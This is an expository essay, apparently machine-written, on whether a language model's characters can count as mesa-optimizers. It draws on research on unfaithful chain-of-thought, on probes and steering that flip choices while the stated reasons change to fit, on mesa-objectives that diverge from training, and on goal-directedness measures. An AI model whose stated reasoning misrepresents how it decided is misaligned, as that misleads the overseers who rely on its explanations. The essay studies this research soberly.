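# Can a character whose written reasoning is unfaithful count as an optimizer?

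## What happens when a character's stated reasons are not how its choice was computed?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a story, it writes what comes next, and given a question in a chat layout, it writes a reply. The text often presents a character, such as a detective or a chatbot's polite default assistant, who weighs options, chooses one and gives reasons. Those reasons sometimes misdescribe the calculations that produced the choice, though readers will naturally take them as an account of how it was made.

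The *network* is the trained language model, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the computation they carry out. A *character* is the person-like speaker that the network's text presents, whether an invented figure or the default assistant. A character's written reasoning is *unfaithful* when it misstates how the network computed the character's choice.

AI safety researchers have asked whether a trained network can contain an optimizer, which is roughly something that searches among candidates for one that scores well by a standard it represents internally. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a learned optimizer a *mesa-optimizer* in 2019. A character who compares options and picks the best one looks like an optimizer. But if its written reasoning is unfaithful, the comparison may have happened somewhere else or not at all, so this appearance may be misleading.

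### How a language model produces text

Before a network processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers without technical training. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small networks and more than a hundred in some large ones. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a second step changes each vector separately. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but has very different vectors in the two sentences by the last layer.

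These intermediate vectors are called the network's *hidden states*, though anyone who runs a network on their own machine can print out every number in them. The numbers are hard to interpret because they have no labels.

At the top of the stack, the network turns the hidden state at the latest position into a probability for every token on the list. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula:

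p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁) = softmax(hᵢ Wₒ)

Here xᵢ is the next token, hᵢ is the hidden state that encodes the text before it, and Wₒ is a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying hᵢ by Wₒ gives one score per token. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a network might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. Computing these probabilities once from an input is called a *forward pass*.

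A forward pass gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. The rule can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. Values below 1 favor the likely tokens even more, and values above 1 give the unlikely ones a better chance. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The prompt and the output so far make up the *transcript*, which is the network's only input.

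Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, lays the process out as a causal chain that runs from the token history to the model's state, then to the token scores, the selection of a token and the next token itself. With the weights fixed, the transcript settles the hidden states completely. So a network keeps no private notebook between one token and the next. (Programs do store earlier hidden states to save time, but they could recompute every one of them from the transcript.)

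Shkolnikov illustrates the consequence with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks what the number was, and the model answers, say, 7. If we replay the game many times, with random sampling only in the last reply, the replays can end in different numbers. Their hidden states were identical up to that reply, so no run can have had its own number before then. When a character reports or explains an earlier choice, the network computes the report afresh from the transcript, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches what the earlier forward passes did.

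*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares one such explanation with the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway in the hidden states estimated the rough size of the sum, a parallel one worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it got there, the assistant described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the network learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, and separately learns to do them by whatever internal route works. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a simplified stand-in for the real network, although they also confirmed effects by altering the real one.

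### Choices that come before their reasons

In the addition case, the model wrote its answer before anyone asked for an explanation. Most written deliberation gives the reasons first and the choice at the end, but even then the reasons may not have produced the choice, because hidden states can carry information about words that are still many tokens away. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its hidden states represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

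In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied answers that, unlike rhymes, come with stated reasons. They gave five small networks yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and had them reason in writing before answering. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning began, then subtracted the average state for examples that ended in "no" from the average for those that ended in "yes". The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. They used how closely a new hidden state points along this direction to predict the answer. Researchers call this kind of tool a *probe*.

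Cox and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC exceeded 0.98 for all five networks on spotting anachronisms and on judging social conduct, and it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. Logical deduction had the lowest range, 0.69 to 0.88, and was also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most. Much of the answer on that task seems to have formed during the writing.

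To test whether the hidden states affect the answer or only predict it, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" direction to them while the network wrote, a technique called steering. Answers often flipped, and did so more often than under equally strong steering in unrelated directions. The written reasoning frequently changed to support the new answer. In one sports example, the network first stated a true premise and answered correctly, but under steering it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reached the wrong answer from there. In other runs, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One weakness is that steering continued through the final answer, so some flips may come from its direct effect on the answer word. Steering also had little success on the one *reasoning model* they tried, a network trained to deliberate at length before it answers.

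Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models choosing whether to call an outside tool. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for each model on every test set. With the models in reasoning mode, steering at the strongest setting flipped between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of steering. As a control, the researchers steered along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no choices.

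In one of their cases, a user asks the assistant to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without intervention, the model reasons that it has no way to play music and declines. When pushed toward calling a tool, it goes through much the same considerations, decides that the user may want the volume at 100, and sets it. A reader who saw only the second text would think that slightly foolish reasoning had led the model to set the volume, because the push that changed the outcome doesn't appear in the text.

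In a smaller study of a more everyday decision, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) asked an open model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, usually after plausible remarks about distance and effort. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read the first model's states just before the recommendation. It read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Jo calls the result preliminary, and the second model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. On a check where the answer was already in view, one wording succeeded 11 times out of 16 and another only twice. Still, 5 of the 6 runs that ended with "drive" also read as "walk" beforehand. If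 those readings are right, the early state was a leaning that later reasoning could overturn.

A choice that a probe can read early may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a network would give if stopped and asked changed a good deal during the written reasoning, and usually became stably correct only near the end. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the preference for an action typically settled earlier, well before the reasoning finished. Difficulty seems to explain some of the variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe on the hidden states with a second model that read only the written reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe could name the final answer long before the second model could. On graduate-level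 science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, one of the large reasoning models tested, which suggests that the written reasoning helped produce the answer there.

The steering results are the better evidence that a choice can be settled before its reasons, because changing the hidden states changed both the choice and the reasons given for it. All of this work is on assistants and task-performing agents, not invented figures in stories. A network writes both by the same loop of forward passes, so the same thing could happen to an invented character, though how often it does is unknown.

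### Mara's route

The following example is a thought experiment that nobody has run on a network. Mara is a courier in a story that a network is writing. She stands at point 0 on a straight street, where east is positive, and has to deliver to stop A at +2, stop B at −3 and stop C at +8. She can visit them in any of six orders and does not have to return.

| Order | Legs | Total length |
|---|---|---|
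| ABC | 2 + 5 + 11 | 18 |
| ACB | 2 + 6 + 11 | 19 |
| BAC | 3 + 5 + 6 | 14 |
| BCA | 3 + 11 + 6 | 20 |
| CAB | 8 + 6 + 5 | 19 |
| CBA | 8 + 11 + 5 | 24 |

Mara picks BAC, the shortest route, and writes, "I start at the western end and work east." That rule does yield BAC, because B lies furthest west and C furthest east. But suppose the network's hidden states already encoded BAC before the first word of that reason, and the network had reached it some other way. It may have computed something like the totals for the six routes and taken the smallest, or it may have used a shortcut learned in training that doesn't compare routes.

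The computation behind Mara's choice may have depended only on distance, but her stated rule never mentions it. Someone who believed her would conclude that she cares about tidiness or compass directions, and that she chose the short route by luck.

The network is an obvious candidate for the optimizer because it did the computing. But the route is Mara's, and if the story calls for a courier who wants to finish early, the wish for a short route seems to be hers too. Shkolnikov warns against attributing that wish to the network too quickly, since an objective that a prompt assigns to a character does not thereby become the network's. And if the network used a computational shortcut, perhaps neither optimized, because nothing searched for a short route.

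The answer determines whose goal to study, since a goal that belongs to the network could influence any character it writes, while a goal that belongs to Mara might be limited to her story. It also determines whether one can learn what that goal is by reading a character's reasons.

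## What does a system need to count as a mesa-optimizer?

Whether an optimizer chose Mara's route depends partly on how "optimizer" is defined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

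The search space is a set of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). The objective function gives each candidate a score, and the search picks candidates that score well. "Internally" means the system does this itself, while it runs. A phone's navigation app meets all these conditions when it compares several routes, estimates the time for each and shows the fastest.

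A bottle cap meets none of these requirements. It keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The search happened earlier, when a person looked for a tool that would hold the water in. Filan introduced the example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* and gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was arguing against a type of definition on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal fares better than it would with the system missing or scrambled. Bottle caps would count under such a definition, because bottles spill without them. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added that such definitions also exclude real optimizers. An optimizer might make no difference, for instance, if a backup would have produced the same outcome.

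Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the cap that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically carries out. Two programs could give the same output for every input even though only one of them is an optimizer. It also follows that a product of optimization need not be an optimizer. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything.

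### Two optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the *base optimizer*. For a language model, this is some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's score on a *base objective*, such as predicting the next token. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the standard it uses to score candidates is its *mesa-objective*. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.

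The two objectives can differ. In one of the paper's examples, programmers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for paths to red things would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate just as skillfully to a red object instead of a door. A network that writes Mara's story could also have an objective that nobody gave it. If it scores routes by length, its mesa-objective is a short walk, even though training scored it only on text.

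The *behavioral objective* is the objective a system appears to optimize, judging by its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed choices a reward function that would make those choices good. The perfect version is an idealization, and usually many reward functions fit the same choices. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, because we can always write a function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. The cap optimizes that function perfectly, but we learn nothing about the cap from this.

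A system can have a nontrivial behavioral objective, such as winning a game, and still lack a mesa-objective. In a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. The agents clearly looked as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they relied on a large collection of learned habits, with little or no search, and looked purposeful because training had kept the habits that won games.

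Hubinger and colleagues also clarify that a mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, when it carries out an optimization process, rather than a subsystem or subagent within it. The term applies to the trained network because gradient descent produced the network and the network computes the output. At face value, this counts against calling Mara a mesa-optimizer, though how much depends on what a character is.

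Calling the whole network a mesa-optimizer is a little awkward when search is a small part of what it does. In a related puzzle on AXRP, Filan asked whether someone who searches through plans for the year, decides to play Go, and then searches for good moves during a game is an optimizer inside an optimizer. Hubinger thought not, since the same mental machinery probably does both searches, so the person is one optimizer with different objectives at different times. By the same reasoning, a network that scores routes in one story and chess moves in the next could be one mesa-optimizer with no single mesa-objective.

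It would also be an optimizer in a fairly modest sense. *Two senses of “optimizer”*, a post by one of the 2019 paper's authors, distinguishes a program that solves optimization problems from a system that optimizes its surroundings. The second is not simply a stronger version of the first, and the first might even be better at solving problems. A network that finds the shortest of six routes has solved a problem, but this doesn't show whether it would act to make anything happen.

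"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is concerned with systems that push consistently toward some unsafe outcome, and it assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. A footnote concedes that a network might pursue a goal consistently without search, or search without having a consistent goal.

### Three ways to arrive at BAC

The network could have computed Mara's route in several ways. Here are three possible routines, which all output BAC:

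- **S** adds up the legs of all six orders and takes the order with the smallest total.
- **H** compares the distances to the two ends of the street, 3 and 8, goes to the nearer end and then sweeps across to the other.
- **T** looks up the three positions in a table stored during training and reads off the entry, "BAC".

S qualifies as an optimizer. The six orders are its candidates and the total length is its score. If training produced a network that runs S in its hidden states, the network is a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. (Whether S would still be internal if the network wrote its sums into the transcript and read them back is a separate question.)

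T doesn't qualify, because it never compares routes. It searches only in the everyday sense of looking for the entry with a matching position. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Some process may have compared routes to fill the table, as a designer compared tools before settling on the cap, but it ended before the story began.

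T also needs far more storage than S. If the three stops can be at different whole-number positions up to 10 on either side of Mara, the table needs 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 entries. S can handle all of those streets with one short procedure. Hubinger made the same comparison on AXRP, saying that a lookup table is bigger than an optimizer but faster, because the optimizer has to work through options.

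H is harder to classify because it always finds the shortest route when there are stops on both sides. Mara has to reach both ends, and after reaching the first she must walk the whole distance between them, which is 11 here. The total therefore depends only on which end she reaches first. Starting with the nearer end gives 3 + 11 = 14, while starting with the farther end gives 8 + 11 = 19.

One can describe this as a search with two candidates, "west end first" and "east end first". The score is the distance to the first end. Each route's total length is that distance plus 11, so the score ranks the routes in the same order as their total lengths would. The definition sets no minimum number of candidates, so two may be enough.

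Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. Mara's choice of one order out of six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. S does all of this selection while the network writes the story. H does only 1 bit of it, because most of the narrowing took place before H ran, when its rule excluded the four orders that don't sweep from one end to the other. T does no selection.

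H looks less like a search for the shortest route if we change what Mara wants. Suppose her employer pays by distance and she would like the longest route. If we change S to pick the largest total instead of the smallest, it gives CBA, at 24. If we change H to go to the farther end first, it gives CAB, which is only 19. H's rule is useful to someone who wants a short walk, but it only compares two distances and never uses the total length of a route.

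The paper's tic-tac-toe example is similar. A few simple rules give perfect play, so training need not produce a network that searches through moves. H seems to be a rule of this kind, or at most a small search for the nearer end, and a yes-or-no definition doesn't describe it very well.

Other writers prefer a scale. One summary of Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* recommends treating its two categories as ends of a spectrum. Direct optimization works out a good answer for the case at hand, as S does, and amortized optimization uses what was learned from earlier cases, as T does. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behavior guided by predictions about an outcome from behavior selected because it led to that outcome, and says that real cases often mix the two. H would fall somewhere in the middle on either view.

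### When is an objective "explicitly represented"?

In S the objective is easy to find because the routine computes a total for every order. The computations in a trained network aren't labelled, and the 2019 paper gives no test for when an objective inside a network counts as explicit. The paper states that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one.

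Humans are already a difficult case. The paper uses evolution as an example of a base optimizer and human brains as the mesa-optimizers it produced, but the forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that humans don't meet the paper's definition. In the replies, the poster suggests that a brain usually weighs three or four alternatives at most, that habit does most of the selecting before any weighing starts, and that there is little reason to think the brain scores even those few against an explicit objective. Evolution also fits the definition awkwardly. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* compares it with the definition and urges much more care in using it as an analogy for AI development.

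Some respondents thought that people obviously do search at times, for example when they work out how to get out of debt. One compared three prisoners. Alice spends every waking moment working on her escape. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour gathering information and working on a plan. Bob's day looks much more like Carol's than Alice's, but a prison architect should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. On this view, a system can count as a mesa-optimizer even if search explains only a small part of what it does. That seems right for language models too, since a network still runs S even if it does so for only one paragraph.

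Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that it was reasonable to think that humans sometimes search and plan, and that they have goals in a mechanistic sense, but he called humans "relatively non-central" examples. Searching before every movement would take too much effort, so people may use search mainly to revise their habits.

This dispute is partly about what "explicit" means. In another reply to the post, a commenter asked why an objective encoded in the connections between neurons shouldn't count. The post's author answered that an objective is explicit only if one can extract it easily, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very hard. By that definition, a better brain scanner could make an objective explicit without any change in the brain. This fits poorly with the claim that being an optimizer depends on internal structure.

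On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written program for getting through a maze. Its variable `my_utility` stands for having a long path, but its `my_maximizer` function picks the smallest value, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said that the mesa-objective is the negative of whatever `my_utility` names. His answer suggests a better reading, in which the objective is the standard the program actually uses to select, even if its labels are wrong. Mara's remark about starting in the west could be wrong in the same way.

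On a stricter view, a system contains an objective only if someone could replace that objective with another. One critic applied this view to networks whose layers had learned to compute steps of gradient descent on one fixed measure of error. The critic distinguished programs that can work out the derivative of any function from programs that compute a single function that happens to be the derivative of something else. The networks belonged to the second group, the critic argued, because they had no general procedure that one could apply to a different error measure. If a fixed calculation were enough, every program would be an optimizer, since we could always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it does, just as we could choose a trivial objective for the bottle cap.

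S passes this test if its scoring and comparing are separate steps, because a programmer could then replace length with, say, the number of hills without changing anything else. In a network, though, the same weights might do both. The network would still compute and compare six totals, but nobody could change its objective without rebuilding most of the routine. It is also unclear when a changed routine stops being the old one with a new objective. The 2019 definition requires only that the system represent its objective, so replaceability is better treated as good evidence of an objective than as a requirement for having one.

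### Why Hubinger looks inside

The critics also object that the definition leaves out some of the failures it was meant to explain. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a small network trained in a maze game with chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network follows a wall until it sees a key, then moves toward it. Like H, it uses a simple rule with hardly any search. Yet it may keep going to keys in a new setting where its designers want something else.

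One of the 2019 paper's authors accepted much of this in the replies, was happy to drop the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers, and thought it more important that a system's own goals can differ from the reward that shaped it. Hubinger later restated his terms in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. There, "inner alignment" means the match between mesa-objective and base objective, so it applies only where there is a mesa-optimizer. "Objective robustness" is broader, and even a system that does no search can lack it.

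On AXRP, Hubinger said he still wanted a definition based on mechanism, though he didn't think behavioral definitions were mistaken. He wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and he found that very hard to estimate without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior, and that researchers understand behavior much better than a network's internals. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that many different networks can behave equally well in training. Which of them training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the kinds of internal structure it tends to favor. Those networks may behave differently in new situations. For example, S and T agree on every street in the table, but T has no answer for a street outside it.

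The 2019 paper has a simple model of when training should favor search:

x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

Here P is the total optimization power of the training process in bits, and N is the number of situations the network must handle, each needing its own policy. The network does x bits of search each time it runs, and training uses f(x) bits to give it that ability. Training divides the remaining power, P − f(x), among the N situations, while the network can apply all x bits to each one. The best amount of search, x*, maximizes the sum of x and each situation's share of the remaining training power.

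Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each, and one with search gets 500 / 10 + 20 = 70. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 20.5, so search is far better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One of these assumptions fails on Mara's street, because H is a single rule that works for every street with stops on both sides. Training might therefore produce H even if it included thousands of different streets.

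Filan also asked whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category to worry about, since a table could in principle copy everything a dangerous optimizer does. Hubinger replied that training would be very unlikely to produce such a table, because it would have to store good answers even for situations that never came up in training. That is a reasonable answer about what training will produce, but such a table would still be just as harmful as the optimizer if it existed.

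A definition based on mechanism is also hard to apply. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea. He guessed that most networks at the time were not, but researchers couldn't see inside them well enough to know whether they were searching.

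## Can behaviour show that something optimizes, or must one look inside?

Watching what a network does is much easier than finding out which algorithm it runs. We can judge whether something optimizes by what it does across many situations (a *behavioral criterion*) or by the algorithm it runs (a *mechanistic criterion*, such as the 2019 definition). Even under a mechanistic criterion, behavior could be good evidence about the algorithm. According to one well-known view in philosophy, we can attribute a goal to something without knowing its algorithm.

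### Goals as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett held that view. We can predict an alarm clock from its design, but many systems are too complicated to predict from their design or their physics. For those we can take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the system has certain beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to protect its queen without having read its code. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

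MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a measure. They take a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and work out how an agent optimizing it would tend to choose. Such an agent might be more or less competent, so they consider every level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing option d in situation s is

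π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably. Many patterns of choice could reach the same average utility, and this formula gives the most random of them, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is then

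MEG = max_β average[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the system's actual choices, n is the number of options, and 1/n is the probability of each option under a uniform guess. MEG measures how much better the goal lets one predict the choices than guessing does. It is in nats because the logarithms are natural. For a series of decisions, one adds the terms in brackets.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β predicts exactly that rate, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. A uniform guess gets −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such negative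 cases a minus sign.

### Mara gets a second street

On the street described earlier, Mara took the route BAC and explained that she starts at the western end and works east. BAC was both the shortest of the six orders and the order from west to east. "Minimizes distance" and "sweeps from the west" therefore both predict her choice perfectly, and each scores ln 6, or 1.79 nats, so her choice on that street is no evidence against her explanation.

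Suppose the story continues the next day on another street, with stop A at +3, stop B at −8 and stop C at −2.

| Order | Legs | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 + 11 + 6 | 20 |
| ACB | 3 + 5 + 6 | 14 |
| BAC | 8 + 11 + 5 | 24 |
| BCA | 8 + 6 + 5 | 19 |
| CAB | 2 + 5 + 11 | 18 |
| CBA | 2 + 6 + 11 | 19 |

The shortest order is now ACB, while the west-to-east order is BCA. If the network writes that Mara takes ACB, "minimizes distance" has predicted both her choices and still scores 1.79 nats per choice.

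"Sweeps from the west" has predicted only one of Mara's two choices. To score it, we give the west-to-east order a utility of 1 and the other five orders a utility of 0. An agent with this utility chooses west-to-east with probability p and each of the other orders with probability (1 − p)/5. The average log probability of the two choices is ½[ln p + ln((1 − p)/5)], which is highest at p = ½, where it equals ½(ln 0.5 + ln 0.1) = −1.50. Subtracting ln(1/6), which is −1.79, leaves about 0.29 nats per choice.

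Two choices are not much data, but they favor distance over the sweep as Mara's goal. The pair of routes is 36 times as likely if her goal is distance as it is under random choice, but only 1.8 times as likely if her goal is the sweep. Someone could defend Mara by saying that she followed one rule on the first day and another on the second. Her behavior can't exclude that, but a rule that needs a new exception for every street soon stops predicting anything.

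So we can reject Mara's stated rule without looking inside the network, but we can't tell from the same choices which routine the network ran. S adds up all six routes and picks ACB because 14 is the smallest total. H goes to the nearer end and sweeps across. It compares 3 with 8, starts at A and works west, which also gives ACB. T, the stored table, covers both streets and has the right entry for each. All three score 1.79, and they would keep the same score on every other street in the table if its entries are correct.

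MacDermott and colleagues found a related problem when they scored how strongly agents aimed at a goal in CliffWorld, a small grid world where the agent tries to get from one corner to another without being blown off a cliff. Random moves lowered the score. The researchers then enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four and gave the agent the best policy for each version. The score for the official goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. But when a small neural network was free to find whichever utility function predicted the agent best, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked like an agent whose goal was only those squares. Similarly, "go to the nearer end and sweep" describes Mara's routes just as well as "keep the walk short", and her two choices don't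 make either one the real goal.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. Given enough freedom, some utility function will always reward exactly what a system does, as with the bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would tell us little. Mara's score is more informative because the map fixes the length of each route before she chooses.

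### Trying hard and doing badly

A system may miss a goal because it lacks the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀])

R is the reward on a task, and E is its expected value. The policy π is what the model actually does, π₀ chooses at random, and the maximum is over all policies πc with the model's level of relevant capability. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

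On Mara's streets, the reward could be the negative of the distance walked. The six totals average 19 on both streets, and the shortest is 14 on both. A courier who really followed Mara's rule would walk 19 on the second street, so she would score 0 there. If the network writing the courier is poor at sums and averages 16 even when its only task is to find short routes, then a courier who averages 16 in its story scores (19 − 16)/(19 − 16) = 1.

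Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error, typically 10% of the block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a height when that was all it had to do. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build with that accuracy, and compared the result with the towers it actually built.

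Most models fell short of what they could do. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the tests measure something fairly stable about a model. However, Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 and had to leave out reasoning models because those models often made up the simulated world's responses.

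The method measures only how hard a model works toward the goal in its prompt. A model that takes too few measurements might be careless, or it might be pursuing another goal that its training encouraged, such as finishing quickly. Similarly, a network that gave Mara a long walk could be doing badly at her goal but very well at another, such as writing an entertaining story.

### Machines that answer from a table

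The philosopher Ned Block thought that even perfect behavior could mislead us. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Their machine takes whatever a judge types, finds a stored conversation that begins that way and gives the next line. T is a small machine of this kind. Block's machine would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but he argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

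In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture could consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will reach the goal. The longer form of Garrabrant's conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The causal history covers Block's machine, which may look like a counterexample, because somebody had to work out its answers. The third possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of the tables would play perfect chess, but something would have to search for it among the others.

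Even if this conjecture is true, it wouldn't help much in deciding whether a network is a mesa-optimizer. Every trained network has an optimizer in its history, namely gradient descent, but the 2019 definition counts only a search inside the network while it runs.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) considers the narrower question of when good performance implies that the system itself has agent structure. He suggests excluding lookup tables either by requiring good performance in a wider range of environments, since any finite table eventually runs out of entries, or by limiting the length of the program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that even the most efficient encoding of a table grows with the number of entries. A length limit would therefore exclude T long before it excluded S.

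Neither requirement necessarily excludes simple rules like H, which is even shorter than S. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where a program with no plan or map can always reach the exit by keeping to the left wall. He thinks a sufficiently diverse set of environments would exclude such rules, but he says his team did not yet have a theorem, or even a conjecture precise enough to try to prove. He would find a disproof just as exciting, because it would show that something could perform very well in a wide range of environments without being built like an agent.

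For now, we can't infer from a network's good choices alone that it performs a search internally. The inference easily fails when the range of situations is narrow, as it is on Mara's street.

### Looking for goals in hidden states

Probes, which read information from hidden states, are one way to look inside. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained one to detect goal-directedness in general. They began with small artificial worlds, where they either drew a policy at random or drew a reward function at random and found a policy that does well on it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first. If both methods are equally common and a classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the second, this ratio is p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 would score 4.

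They then tried something similar on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on math problems with feedback on every token, and others with feedback on a single random token per text. They compare the first kind to an agent that gets frequent rewards, and the second to one that gets rare rewards and so has to plan further ahead. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their hidden states. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of math problems, and it placed copies trained with feedback on ten tokens in between.

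This is evidence that the kind of feedback leaves a trace inside a network, but the trace may have little to do with goals. The copies differed in how many tokens they got feedback on, and a network could show signs of this without planning any further ahead. The classifier also can't identify a particular goal. If we used it on the network that wrote Mara, we might learn something about how that network was trained, but not whether it compared distances.

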